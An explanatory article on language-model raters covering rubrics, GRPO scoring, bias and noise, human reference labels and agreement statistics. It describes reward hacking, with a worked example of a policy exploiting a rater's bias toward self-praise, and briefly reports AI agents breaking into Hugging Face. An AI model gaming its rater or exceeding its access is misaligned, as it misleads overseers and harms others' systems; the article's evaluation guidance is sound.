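# Model-based raters for evaluating AI outputs: agreement with people, consistency, and resistance to reward hacking

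## What a model rater is and how it is used

A model rater is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems in place of people. The output can be a summary, medical advice, an advertising slogan or the full record of a software agent's work on a task. These outputs have no answer key, so a simple program cannot mark them, and having people read them all is slow and expensive. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, say that model raters play a critical role in scaling and standardising the evaluation of generative AI.

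Model raters have several names. Research papers mostly use "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Google Cloud calls them "autoraters" in its evaluation service, and *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) uses "autograders". "Model grader" is also common.

### One rating from start to finish

Google teaches web developers to build a model rater through an example application, ThemeBuilder, which generates a motto and a colour palette for a company. In one record in Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, the task describes a company called Rawrr!, whose audience is children aged five to ten and whose tone should be prehistoric, loud and fun. The application's output is the motto "Experiencing the prehistoric era."

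Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* defines a good motto with a rubric, a written list of criteria: the motto relates to the company's business, appeals to the audience, and has a tone that matches the brief. The prompt to the model rater combines the company's details, the motto, these criteria and a couple of worked examples. In the examples, "YOLO with your money!" fails as the motto of a family bank, while "Lift big or be a loser." passes for a heavy-lifting gym that asked for an aggressive tone. The second motto passes despite being insulting because this rater scores only brand fit, and a separate rater handles toxicity.

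The model rater replies with a short rationale and then a label, PASS or FAIL. The rationale comes first because a language model writes from left to right, so a label at the front could not draw on the reasoning after it. Google fixes this order in the reply's format. The reply is written in JSON, a structured text format, so that a few lines of code can extract the label and store it as a score, 0 for FAIL and 1 for PASS. For the Rawrr! motto, a human rater had already written FAIL because the motto was on theme but too formal for children. This human verdict is the reference label. Checking a model rater against people means comparing its label with the reference label over many such records.

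The choice of rating scale affects every later step. Google recommends PASS and FAIL over a score from 1 to 10, because both people and models tend to bunch their scores in the middle or inflate them out of politeness. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes binary checklists as easy to add up but coarse, and scales with a written description of each level as a middle ground. With PASS and FAIL, two mottos that both pass get the same rating, even if one is better. That hardly matters to a team deciding whether to release a product, but it matters a good deal in training, which relies on the differences between answers.

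The other choice is what goes into the prompt. When Google tested a plugin for coding agents, it first gave its model rater only the agent's closing message. In a test with 11 prompts, the rater marked three runs as failures even though they had met the criteria, according to ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？*, a Japanese press account from October 2026. An agent might check a command's syntax before deleting unused cloud resources, as the criterion required, but not mention the check in its closing message. For a rater to score an agent's conduct, its prompt must include the log of the agent's commands and tool calls.

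### Forms of rating

A model rater can receive the Rawrr! motto in several forms. The table also includes two mottos invented for illustration, a rival ("Stomp, roar, play!") and a copywriter's reference answer ("Get loud like a dinosaur!").

| Form | What the prompt contains | Possible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The one motto | FAIL, or 2 out of 5 |
| Pairwise | The motto and its rival | The rival is better |
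| Reference-based | The motto and the copywriter's answer | FAIL: the theme matches, the energy does not |
| Rubric-based | The motto and the three criteria | Relevance met, audience appeal unmet, tone unmet |

These forms can be combined. Google's rater is both pointwise and rubric-based, and a pairwise prompt can also include a rubric or a reference answer. With pairwise rating, the rater doesn't have to score a motto on an absolute scale, but it picks a winner even when both mottos are bad, and one motto has to come first in the prompt, which can cause position bias. A reference answer helps most when there is one right result, as in a sum. It can make ratings of mottos less accurate, since a good motto may look nothing like the copywriter's.

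A rubric yields several verdicts, and somebody must turn them into one number. Shan and Shao give the usual formula, a weighted sum:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here each s is the score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. With equal weights, the Rawrr! motto gets a third of the available credit. If the developer gives relevance a weight of 0.5 and the other two criteria 0.25 each, the same three verdicts add up to 0.5. The score rises only because the developer considers relevance more important than the other criteria.

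### Measuring a system and training one

Developers use these scores in two ways. The first is to measure a finished system, for example to find out which of two versions is better, how often a product gives unsafe advice, or what an agent did while nobody watched. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues mention a recent case in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in 2026, evaluators investigating the incident used other agents to search the records for harmful actions. The evaluators acknowledged that this method had its own limitations and biases.

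Reinforcement learning uses the model rater's score to train a system. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, the rater scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is the reward, and it is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality the developers want. Most set-ups also subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as.

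A common procedure for the adjustment is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers. The rater scores them all, and the procedure converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and the middle two have no effect. Because the advantages depend only on how the scores compare within the group, a rater that added 0.2 to every score would leave them unchanged, and one that passed all four answers would give the policy no training signal.

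In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that metrics and reward models do essentially the same job, since both score the quality of a text. The two research communities nevertheless work separately, and fewer than 10% of the citations in his analysis crossed from one field to another. He also argues that the similarity has a limit, based on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

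The standard automatic metrics of the 2000s, BLEU (2002) for translation and ROUGE (2004) for summaries, counted the words that an output shared with a human-written reference. When researchers later used such metrics as rewards, as Gehrmann recounts, models learned to produce disfluent text that scored well, so reward gaming is older than model raters. Metrics that compared meaning instead of words reduced this problem. From 2017 onwards, a separate line of work trained reward models, networks that output a score, on human preferences. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI used written principles to guide AI feedback in training. Two papers made prompting a general-purpose model the normal approach in 2023. Liu and colleagues' G-Eval used GPT-4 to score summaries and dialogue against written criteria, and Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench used it to compare chatbots on 80 multi-turn questions.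 Rubric rewards spread quickly in 2025 and 2026, with criteria often written for each individual prompt. Of the 19 methods that Shan and Shao tabulate, nine train with GRPO or an extension of it.

### Quality, bias and noise

A simple equation helps to sort out what can go wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a model rater's score as a sum:

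score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the part of the score that depends on features of the output other than its quality, such as length, flattery or self-praise. It recurs each time the rater scores the same output, while noise is the part of the score that changes from one run to the next.

A motto might have a true quality of 0.40 but get an undeserved 0.30 from a model rater for its confident style. Three runs might return 0.68, 0.73 and 0.69, which makes the rater look dependable, but the average of a hundred runs would still be about 0.30 too high. Averaging repeated ratings reduces noise but not bias, and the spread between runs measures only noise. *Rating Roulette* (2025) uses the term self-reliability for a rater's agreement with itself over several runs with the same prompt and settings. *Reliability without Validity*, an audit of 21 model raters with roughly 541,000 verdicts,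 found high test-retest reliability alongside severe position bias.

Comparing the rater's scores with people's labels tests bias and noise together. If the scores match the labels, bias and noise are both small on those items or happen to offset each other. A mismatch doesn't show which one is responsible, which matters because averaging several runs helps against noise, while a bias calls for a new prompt or a new rater. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) criticizes the existing evidence for offering little guidance on whether failures come from unreliable scoring or from divergence from human judgment.

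Good agreement with people and good consistency are nearly enough when a rater is used for measurement, but not when it is used for training, because the policy changes which outputs the rater receives. Suppose a rater adds 0.5 to the score of any answer that praises itself, and 1% of the answers in the test set do so. The average bias is 0.005, too small for any comparison with people to detect. If a policy then trains against the rater until 90% of its answers contain self-praise, the average bias rises to 0.45, even though the rater has not changed since it was tested.

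The GRPO example shows how the policy gets there. If the scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 are the true qualities, and the worst answer praises itself and gains the 0.5, it scores 0.9, its advantage becomes +1.35, and training makes it more likely. Noise can mislead a single step just as badly. Four equally good answers with chance scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 have the same advantages as the original four, because the procedure divides by the spread. But unlike a bias, which pushes the same way each time, noise favours no particular kind of answer, so its effects largely cancel over thousands of prompts.

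Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in average bias during training while average true quality stays flat or falls. In their experiments, they plant a known bias in a rater and watch the policy find it. Resistance to hacking needs a separate check because agreement and consistency describe the rater on a fixed set of outputs, while hacking depends on how optimisation changes the outputs.

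The equation is a simplification in at least two ways. First, it assumes that each output has one true quality, but Guerdan and colleagues point out that for many items the criteria have several valid readings, so more than one rating is reasonable. Second, whether an error counts as bias or noise depends on what the tester holds fixed. A rater's preference for the answer shown first is a bias if the order never changes, but it appears as variation between runs if the tester shuffles the order each time. Consistency tests that vary the order or the wording therefore catch some biases as well as noise.

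### Google's guidance of October 2026

At the end of October 2026, Google published advice on auditing model raters that is similar to this scheme. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that teams should first run the rater several times on the same outputs and calculate the variance of its scores, because large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric. They should then compare its scores with those of human experts, using a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Finally, they should use several raters instead of one.

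The correction for chance matters because most test sets contain mainly good outputs. If 90 mottos out of 100 are good, a rater that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time and catches none of the ten bad ones. Google's *Build an expert judge*, a page in the same course as the ThemeBuilder example, recommends using Cohen's kappa for two raters, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and aiming for a kappa of at least 0.61.

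Lagonsin describes two techniques that use several raters. One gives each criterion to a separate rater, so that polished formatting does not raise the score for factual accuracy. The other runs at least two different models on the same output and compares their scores, which Google says can reveal a deteriorating evaluation without immediate human review. The second technique calls for some caution, because two models can share a bias, and their agreement can then overstate how well they match human judgment. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries were attributable to their source articles. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other on 89% of items, but the models he tested matched the human labels on only 70 to 74%.

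## Human ratings as the reference

Gehrmann's figure of 70 to 74% agreement depends on the labelers as well as the models. Different labelers, or a different way of combining their answers, could have changed it. When there is no answer key, human judgment defines the correct label, so mistakes in that label affect every later comparison.

### Building a validation set

A validation set is a sample of outputs that both people and the model rater score. A random sample often contains too few bad outputs. If one ThemeBuilder motto in twenty is bad, 100 random mottos include about five bad ones, and a single miss changes the measured share of bad mottos caught by 20 percentage points. The problem is worse for rarer faults. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, built a benchmark for chatbot replies that encourage emotional dependence or hide that the chatbot is a machine. They started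 with 3.2 million prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, filtered for English small talk that had drawn such replies, removed near-duplicates, and were left with 322.

The usual remedy is a stratified sample, which takes a set number of outputs from each group, such as each topic or each suspected fault. The groups shouldn't be based only on the model rater's verdicts, because if developers send people only the outputs that the rater failed, nobody sees the bad ones it passed. A stratified sample also contains the groups in different proportions from real use, so developers need to record how common each group is in real use and weight the results accordingly.

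Human raters need the same rubric and the same information as the model rater. If the model rater gets an agent's full command log and people get only the closing message, they are scoring different things. People should also work alone and without seeing the model's verdict, since a fluent rationale could sway them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends using at least three human raters and publishing their guidelines, training and expertise.

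Somebody then has to turn several ratings into one reference label. Suppose three people score two summaries from 1 to 5, giving the first 5, 5 and 1 and the second 4, 4 and 3. A majority vote labels the first summary 5 and the second 4. It discards the 1, which may have come from the only person who noticed an invented figure. An average counts the 1 but gives both summaries 3.67, which hides the fact that people disagreed much more about the first. In adjudication, another person, usually an expert, reads the ratings and the reasons for them and decides. The adjudicator can side with the lone rater who spotted the error, but the label then depends on one person's judgment and doesn't show the disagreement. Keeping every individual rating alongside the label takes almost no extra effort and lets later analysts combine them differently.

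How much the lost disagreement matters depends on what the ratings are for. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that developers who train or measure a model usually want one target per item. These developers therefore care about what the raters have in common. Other researchers study the differences between people, and a vote removes the data they need.

### Items with more than one reasonable rating

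One person can also find two ratings of the same item equally reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when the rubric doesn't fully define a word like "toxic", or when an item lacks context, as with a joke that is offensive in one culture and harmless in another. Most rating forms don't record this indeterminacy because they force a single choice.

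In this invented example, ten people and two model raters, each run ten times, rate one chatbot reply using two forms. The first form lets them select every answer that could reasonably apply, and the second allows only one.

| Rater | Select all: only "toxic" | Select all: only "not toxic" | Select all: both | Forced choice: toxic / not toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 / 8 |
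| Model rater A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 / 3 |
| Model rater B | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 / 9 |

The five people who find both answers reasonable all choose "not toxic" when they must pick one, while model rater A chooses "toxic" when it accepts both answers but must pick one. B therefore agrees with the human majority on the forced-choice form, and A does not. On the select-all form, A matches people exactly, while B selects "toxic" in only 10% of its runs, compared with 70% of the time for people. A moderator who removes any reply that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic would remove this one based on the people's answers or A's, but leave it up based on B's.

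Nobody can detect this from the forced-choice answers, since ten people with firm opinions could also have split 8 to 2. Guerdan and colleagues prove that analysts can recover the select-all answers only if the form has an option for every combination of answers. For a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option covers the combination of both, provided the instructions tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

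Their experiments covered eight commercial models and 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They chose the best model rater by various measures of agreement, then tested how well it filtered content or estimated how common a property was. On the toxicity task, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh out of eight. Mistral Small was the best model by select-all answers, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's. On the fluency of summaries, choosing by a forced-choice measure added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs. But on one task about logical inference, both approaches picked the same model.

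The datasets held only forced-choice human ratings, so the researchers simulated the select-all answers behind these numbers. They assumed a probability that someone who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and varied it over the range they had measured in the models. When that probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full distribution of answers instead of the majority, did nearly as well as the select-all measure. The eight models, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo, are old, so the rankings are out of date, but the mechanism in the table doesn't depend on how capable a model is.

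Guerdan and colleagues first recommend adding the missing option to the form. Where that is impossible, they suggest select-all ratings, which require more effort from raters and so may cost more. Teams that already have forced-choice data can collect both forced-choice and select-all ratings on a small subset of items. In the experiments, doing this for 100 items led to almost as good a choice of model as collecting select-all ratings for every item.

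### Agreement between people as a yardstick

A model rater that matches the majority label on 75% of items may be poor or excellent, depending on how often a person would match that label. Researchers therefore report how often people agree with each other alongside how often the model agrees with them. The model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

Suppose each of several people gives the right yes-or-no answer on 80% of items and their mistakes are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. A model that is always right agrees with each person on 80%. The gap widens when the reference is a panel's vote, because voting cancels some individual mistakes. The majority of three such people is right on about 90% of items, so the perfect model matches it on 90%, while a fourth such person matches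 it on only 74%. One of the three panel members would match it on 84%, but only because that person's own vote helped decide the result.

Calderon and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under their measure, the best possible rater gives every item the majority label, or the mean score when the ratings are numeric. This rater matches the rest of the panel at least as well as any member does.

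Comparing a model rater with a human rater is fair only if both are measured against the same reference. In *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), model raters decided whether chatbots had refused to help with research misconduct. GPT-5.5 reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.857 against the consensus of three people, and the people's kappas with one another ranged from 0.852 to 0.894. Because a consensus is easier to match than an individual, the like-for-like comparison uses the model raters' agreement with single people, which ranged from 0.804 to 0.922. That comparison still supports the model raters in this case.

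### The alternative annotator test

The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues makes the comparison fair and gives a yes-or-no result. It requires at least three people to have rated the same items.

1. Leave one person out of the panel.
2. For each item, measure how well the model's rating matches the remaining people, and how well the left-out person's rating matches them. With labels, the match is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label. With scores, a smaller error is a better match.
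3. Calculate the share of items on which the model matches at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person matches at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Use a t-test to decide whether the person's share exceeds the model's by less than an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. If the model succeeds against at least half of the people, it may replace a human rater.

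The allowance reflects the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the model and the left-out person tie on 70, the model does better on 14 and the person does better on 16. Counting ties for both, the shares are 0.84 for the model and 0.86 for the person, a difference of 0.02. If the person is an expert, the test statistic is (0.02 − 0.2) / 0.055 = −3.3, and the model passes easily. If the person is a crowd worker, the same data give (0.02 − 0.1) / 0.055 = −1.5, which is not significant, so the model fails. A pass against experts means that the model costs far less than an expert and is not much worse, but it doesn't show that the model is as good.

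The test also makes several assumptions. The items must be a random sample of those the model will rate later, and there should be at least 30 for the t-test to work. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 items were often enough with an allowance of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with 0.1. The test treats the panel's collective opinion as the truth, so a mistake that the model shares with most of the panel counts in the model's favour. The people must also be competent, because a researcher could help a model pass by comparing it with careless raters. For this reason, Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to always report how much the people agree with each other. If agreement is low, they advise using more items and an allowance below 0.1.

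The test also requires the same people to rate every item, which is rare in crowd work. Of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected, 11 did not meet the conditions of this test or of a similar one. Their team, which includes all three inventors of the original test, proposes a replacement. It draws three human ratings per item at random, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement before and after the swap. It repeats this on many resamples of the items. The model passes if agreement falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement. For example, if people agree at 0.60 on a chance-corrected scale, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by at most 0.04.

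With step-by-step reasoning prompts, the 18 models tested passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset. In 49 of those 71, the panel that included the model agreed more than the all-human panel did, so models do exceed the supposed ceiling in practice. Using each model's best prompt out of up to five raised the passes to 95, but the extra attempts also gave models more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

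Two of their warnings apply to any panel. First, a pass means little when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend agreement of at least 0.2. Second, a pass against the whole pool of raters can hide a failure to match a minority of them. Four models passed on a set of conversations rated for safety, but when Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed among Latinx raters.

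### Experts and crowd workers

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. In the datasets of Calderon and colleagues, pairs of crowd workers gave the same label 86% of the time when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, while pairs of experts comparing chatbot conversations did so 66% of the time. Judging whether a diner liked a restaurant takes no special knowledge. Crowd workers agreed only 33% of the time when they had to choose among 16 categories for the relationship between two associated words.

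Experts are worth their cost when an ordinary reader would miss the fault, such as a wrong dose in medical advice. Crowd workers may then agree with one another and all be wrong, and neither a kappa nor a replacement test would reveal the error. When a team can afford only one expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest comparing both the model and a few non-experts with that expert. The result still depends on the non-experts, because weak ones make the model look good.

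### Small audits

Many benchmarks check their model rater on a few dozen items. EUDAIMONIA, by Huang and colleagues, applies 3,147 checks to each of 26 chatbots, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the rater. The first audit of the rater used 90 replies. Six people worked in three pairs, and both members of each pair labelled the same 30 replies. Kappa was 0.71 between Claude and the people, and 0.76 between the people themselves. Huang and colleagues conclude that Claude agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

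Ninety items are too few to establish that. The underlying percentages are 86.7% for Claude and 88.9% for the people, each with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Claude's kappa with individual people ranged from 0.43 to 0.86, but with only 30 items per person, much of that spread could be chance. The six people were also members of the research group, so they may read the rubric more uniformly than outsiders would.

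A second audit by the same team, with 180 new replies, gave lower figures of 0.65 for Claude and 0.73 between people. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been level with Claude in the first audit, at 0.72, but scored 0.59 in the second.

The second audit checked 20 replies for each of the benchmark's nine requirements, and the pooled kappa hid large differences between them. Claude agreed with people 97.5% of the time on made-up personal details but only 70% of the time on flattery, where people agreed with each other 90% of the time. Flattery is among the faults the benchmark reports most often, so one of its main findings depends on one of its rater's weakest judgments. Huang and colleagues also show that the ranking of chatbots hardly changes when GPT-5.4 or Gemini does the rating, which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on the quirks of a single model. But all three models fell well short of human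 agreement on flattery, so they may share an error there.

The SciIntBench audit had three people label 1,000 responses, which cuts the margin of error to about two points. Its kappas are high partly because people can usually tell whether a chatbot refused. For harder questions, Omar and colleagues' estimate that about 100 items are often enough applies to each task separately, and yes-or-no labels need more. By that standard, EUDAIMONIA's nine requirements would need at least 900 items.

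## Measuring agreement between a model rater and people

Suppose a human rater and a model rater each give PASS or FAIL to the same 100 outputs, and the human verdict serves as the reference label. A confusion matrix counts the four possible outcomes:

| | Model passes | Model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human passes** | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| **Human fails** | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| **Total** | 92 | 8 | 100 |

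Accuracy is the share of outputs that get the same verdict from both:

accuracy = (78 + 6) / 100 = 0.84

But a rater that passes everything would score almost as much, 0.80. Sensitivity and specificity show the problem because they treat good and bad outputs separately:

sensitivity = 78 / 80 = 0.975

specificity = 6 / 20 = 0.30

This rater is lenient: it passes almost every good output, but also 14 of the 20 bad ones, a false-positive rate of 0.70. Its accuracy is high only because it makes most of its mistakes on bad outputs, which are rare in the test set. A team using it to block bad outputs would let 70% of them through, and a team using it to estimate the pass rate would report 92% instead of 80%.

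Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, which depends on how often each rater passes an output:

chance agreement = 0.80 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.08 = 0.752

kappa = (0.84 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752) = 0.35

The rater therefore achieves about a third of the possible improvement over chance, well below Google's target of 0.61. The phi coefficient is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts:

phi = (78 × 6 − 2 × 14) / √(80 × 20 × 92 × 8) = 440 / 1,085 = 0.41

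The table below adds a stricter rater, which passes 68 of the 80 good outputs and 4 of the 20 bad ones.

| Rater | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.84 | 0.975 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Stricter | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Passes everything | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | undefined |

The lenient and the stricter rater have the same accuracy, but the stricter one is much better at finding bad outputs. *Reliability without Validity* found that raw agreement overstated by tens of percentage points how well model raters could tell outputs apart.

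Kappa and phi don't show which way a rater errs. If the 2 and the 14 in the confusion matrix were swapped, the model would be too strict instead of too lenient, but accuracy, kappa and phi would stay the same. Researchers therefore need to publish the four counts, or at least sensitivity and specificity, alongside any single coefficient.

### Five names for one number

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau-b, phi and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all the same number on yes-or-no verdicts. Research papers often report several coefficients side by side, which suggests that several pieces of evidence agree, but reporting more than one of these five adds no evidence.

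Phi and the Matthews coefficient are Pearson's correlation applied to zeros and ones. Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank, but when every score is pass or fail, all the fails share one rank and all the passes share another. This only relabels the two values, so Spearman's correlation equals Pearson's.

Kendall's tau-b compares outputs two at a time. In the example, the raters put 78 × 6 = 468 pairs in the same order, because both pass one output and both fail the other. They put 2 × 14 = 28 pairs in opposite orders, and the rest are tied for at least one rater. Tau-b divides the difference, 440, by the square root of 1,600 × 736. These are the numbers of pairs in which the human and the model, respectively, pass one output and fail the other. The result is again 0.41.

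Kappa has the same numerator, 440, but its denominator is 1,240, the ordinary average of 80 × 8 = 640 and 92 × 20 = 1,840. Phi's denominator, 1,085, is the geometric mean of those two numbers. The ordinary average is larger unless the two numbers are equal, which happens only when both raters pass the same share of outputs. So if agreement is better than chance and the pass rates differ, kappa is lower than phi. The gap is 0.05 for the lenient rater, with pass rates of 92% and 80%, and about 0.01 for the stricter one, with pass rates of 72% and 80%.

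Rao and Callison-Burch also audited 24 papers on model raters. Eleven mainly covered graded scores, seven pairwise choices and only three yes-or-no verdicts. Papers that reported several correlations, such as G-Eval, mostly did so for graded scores, where the coefficients differ. They found no clear case of a paper presenting the same yes-or-no result under several names, so this duplication looks more like a risk for new work with rubrics than a common fault in these papers. Missing information was a more serious problem. Some papers excluded ties, refusals and unusable replies, others merged them into another label, and almost none presented this as a deliberate choice.

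Kappa also depends on the share of good outputs in the test set. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the stricter rater has a kappa of 0.65 if half the outputs are good, 0.57 if 80% are, and 0.29 if 95% are. This makes kappas from different test sets hard to compare. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found high percentage agreement between model raters but kappa-like coefficients near or below zero, particularly in one harm category. This can happen when raters fail few outputs. If two raters each fail 3 outputs out of 100 but never the same one, they agree on 94 outputs and have a kappa of −0.03. Such a result could mean that the raters cannot recognise bad outputs, or that the sample contains too few of them to tell.

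### Scores on a scale

When raters give scores from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong if the reference label is 5. Weighted kappa makes larger disagreements count more. With the common quadratic weights, a difference of two points counts four times as much as a difference of one.

For continuous scores, Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, Spearman's measures how well their rank orders match, and Kendall's is based on how many pairs of outputs are in the same order in both sets. None of them measures whether the scores are equal. If people give four answers scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model rater gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, all three correlations are 1 even though every model score is one point too high.

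The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for absolute agreement includes this offset. It is roughly the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use this formula for n items and k raters:

ICC = (MS_items − MS_error) / (MS_items + (k − 1) × MS_error + (k/n) × (MS_raters − MS_error))

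Each MS is a mean square, a measure of variation. MS_items reflects how much the items' average scores differ, MS_raters reflects how much the raters' averages differ, and MS_error reflects the remaining variation. In the example with four answers and two raters, these are 3.33, 2 and 0, so the ICC is 3.33 / (3.33 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.77. If the model rater added two points to each score instead of one, the ICC would fall to 0.45, but the correlations would still be 1.

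An offset doesn't change the ranking of systems scored by the same rater, or the advantages in GRPO. But it matters if a team releases only answers that score at least 4, because the one-point offset then lets through two answers instead of one.

Two raters' scores can be strongly correlated even when one rater scores higher on average. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) compared two model raters, DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 595 items. Their scores had a correlation of 0.895, but Gemini's were 0.122 higher on average, which is more than the standard deviation of the differences between their scores (0.090). *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 model raters with three experts on 1,994 answers. Thirty-six reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. Only 27 of these also passed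 a test based on kappa, which required a model's agreement with individual experts to be no more than one standard deviation below the experts' agreement with each other.

The ICC has a weakness similar to kappa's. It depends on how much the items differ, so small errors lower it a good deal when the items receive similar scores. Li and colleagues compared the average scores of six models with those of 12 graduate students on a scale from 0 to 5. On STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are, the average gap was 10.2% of the scale and the ICC was 0.905. On MT-Bench the gap was smaller, at 8.5%, but the ICC was only 0.517. With only 25 items per benchmark, the exact values are uncertain, but the contrast is a good reason to report the average error next to the ICC.

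### Ties and abstentions

A model rater may answer that it cannot assess a criterion, for example because the output doesn't contain the necessary information. Human raters sometimes do the same. Rao and Callison-Burch illustrate the consequences with 100 verdicts in which the human and the model each choose "met" 45 times, "unmet" 35 times and "cannot assess" 20 times. An analyst can handle the abstentions in three ways:

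| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Verdicts counted | Accuracy | Kappa | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 | Agreement when both raters commit to an answer |
| Count as unmet | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 | Agreement on whether the output shows the criterion is met |
| Keep as a third label | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 | Agreement on the verdict, including when to abstain |

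All three rows come from the same verdicts, and none is correct in general. Leaving out abstentions makes a rater look better if it abstains on difficult outputs, so the result needs to be published with its coverage, which is 70% here. Counting abstentions as unmet makes sense for a criterion such as "cites a source", where missing evidence is a failure, but less sense for "gives the correct dose", where an abstention could be a reason to ask a doctor. Keeping "cannot assess" as a third label preserves the abstentions, but ordinary kappa then treats a disagreement between "met" and "cannot assess" as seriously as one between "met" and "unmet", unless the analyst sets other weights.

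Ties cause the same difficulty in pairwise rating. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five model raters on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The study kept only votes that picked a winner but let the model raters declare a tie. It also recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the two answers changed which chatbot a rater chose. The raters tied on 12 to 22% of comparisons, and each tie counted as a disagreement with the human vote.

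Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of 0.30 and called 15% of comparisons ties. If the human votes were split evenly between the left and right answers, it agreed with people on about 70% of the comparisons where it picked a winner, and its kappa without ties would be about 0.41. The kappa of 0.30 is reasonable for someone who needs a winner every time, and 0.41 is reasonable for someone who can send ties to a person.

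### Single outputs and rankings of systems

Developers often care less about individual verdicts than about which of two systems is better. Agreement on these two things can differ a great deal. In this invented example, people pass 80% of system A's outputs and 70% of system B's:

| Rater | Pass rate, A | Pass rate, B | Accuracy on single outputs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 70% | | |
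| Noisy model rater | 62% | 58% | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Biased model rater | 78% | 84.5% | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The noisy rater gets 30% of verdicts wrong for both systems, on good and bad outputs alike, but still ranks A above B. The biased rater has a sensitivity of 0.95 for both systems, but its specificity is 0.90 for A and only 0.40 for B, perhaps because B writes its bad answers in a confident style. The biased rater does better on both measures of agreement on single outputs, but it ranks B above A.

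With 100 outputs per system, the noisy rater would put B first by chance more than a quarter of the time, but with 1,000 this falls to about 3%. For the biased rater, more outputs would make the wrong ranking more likely.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a formula for what happens when a rater's error rates are the same for both systems:

measured gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

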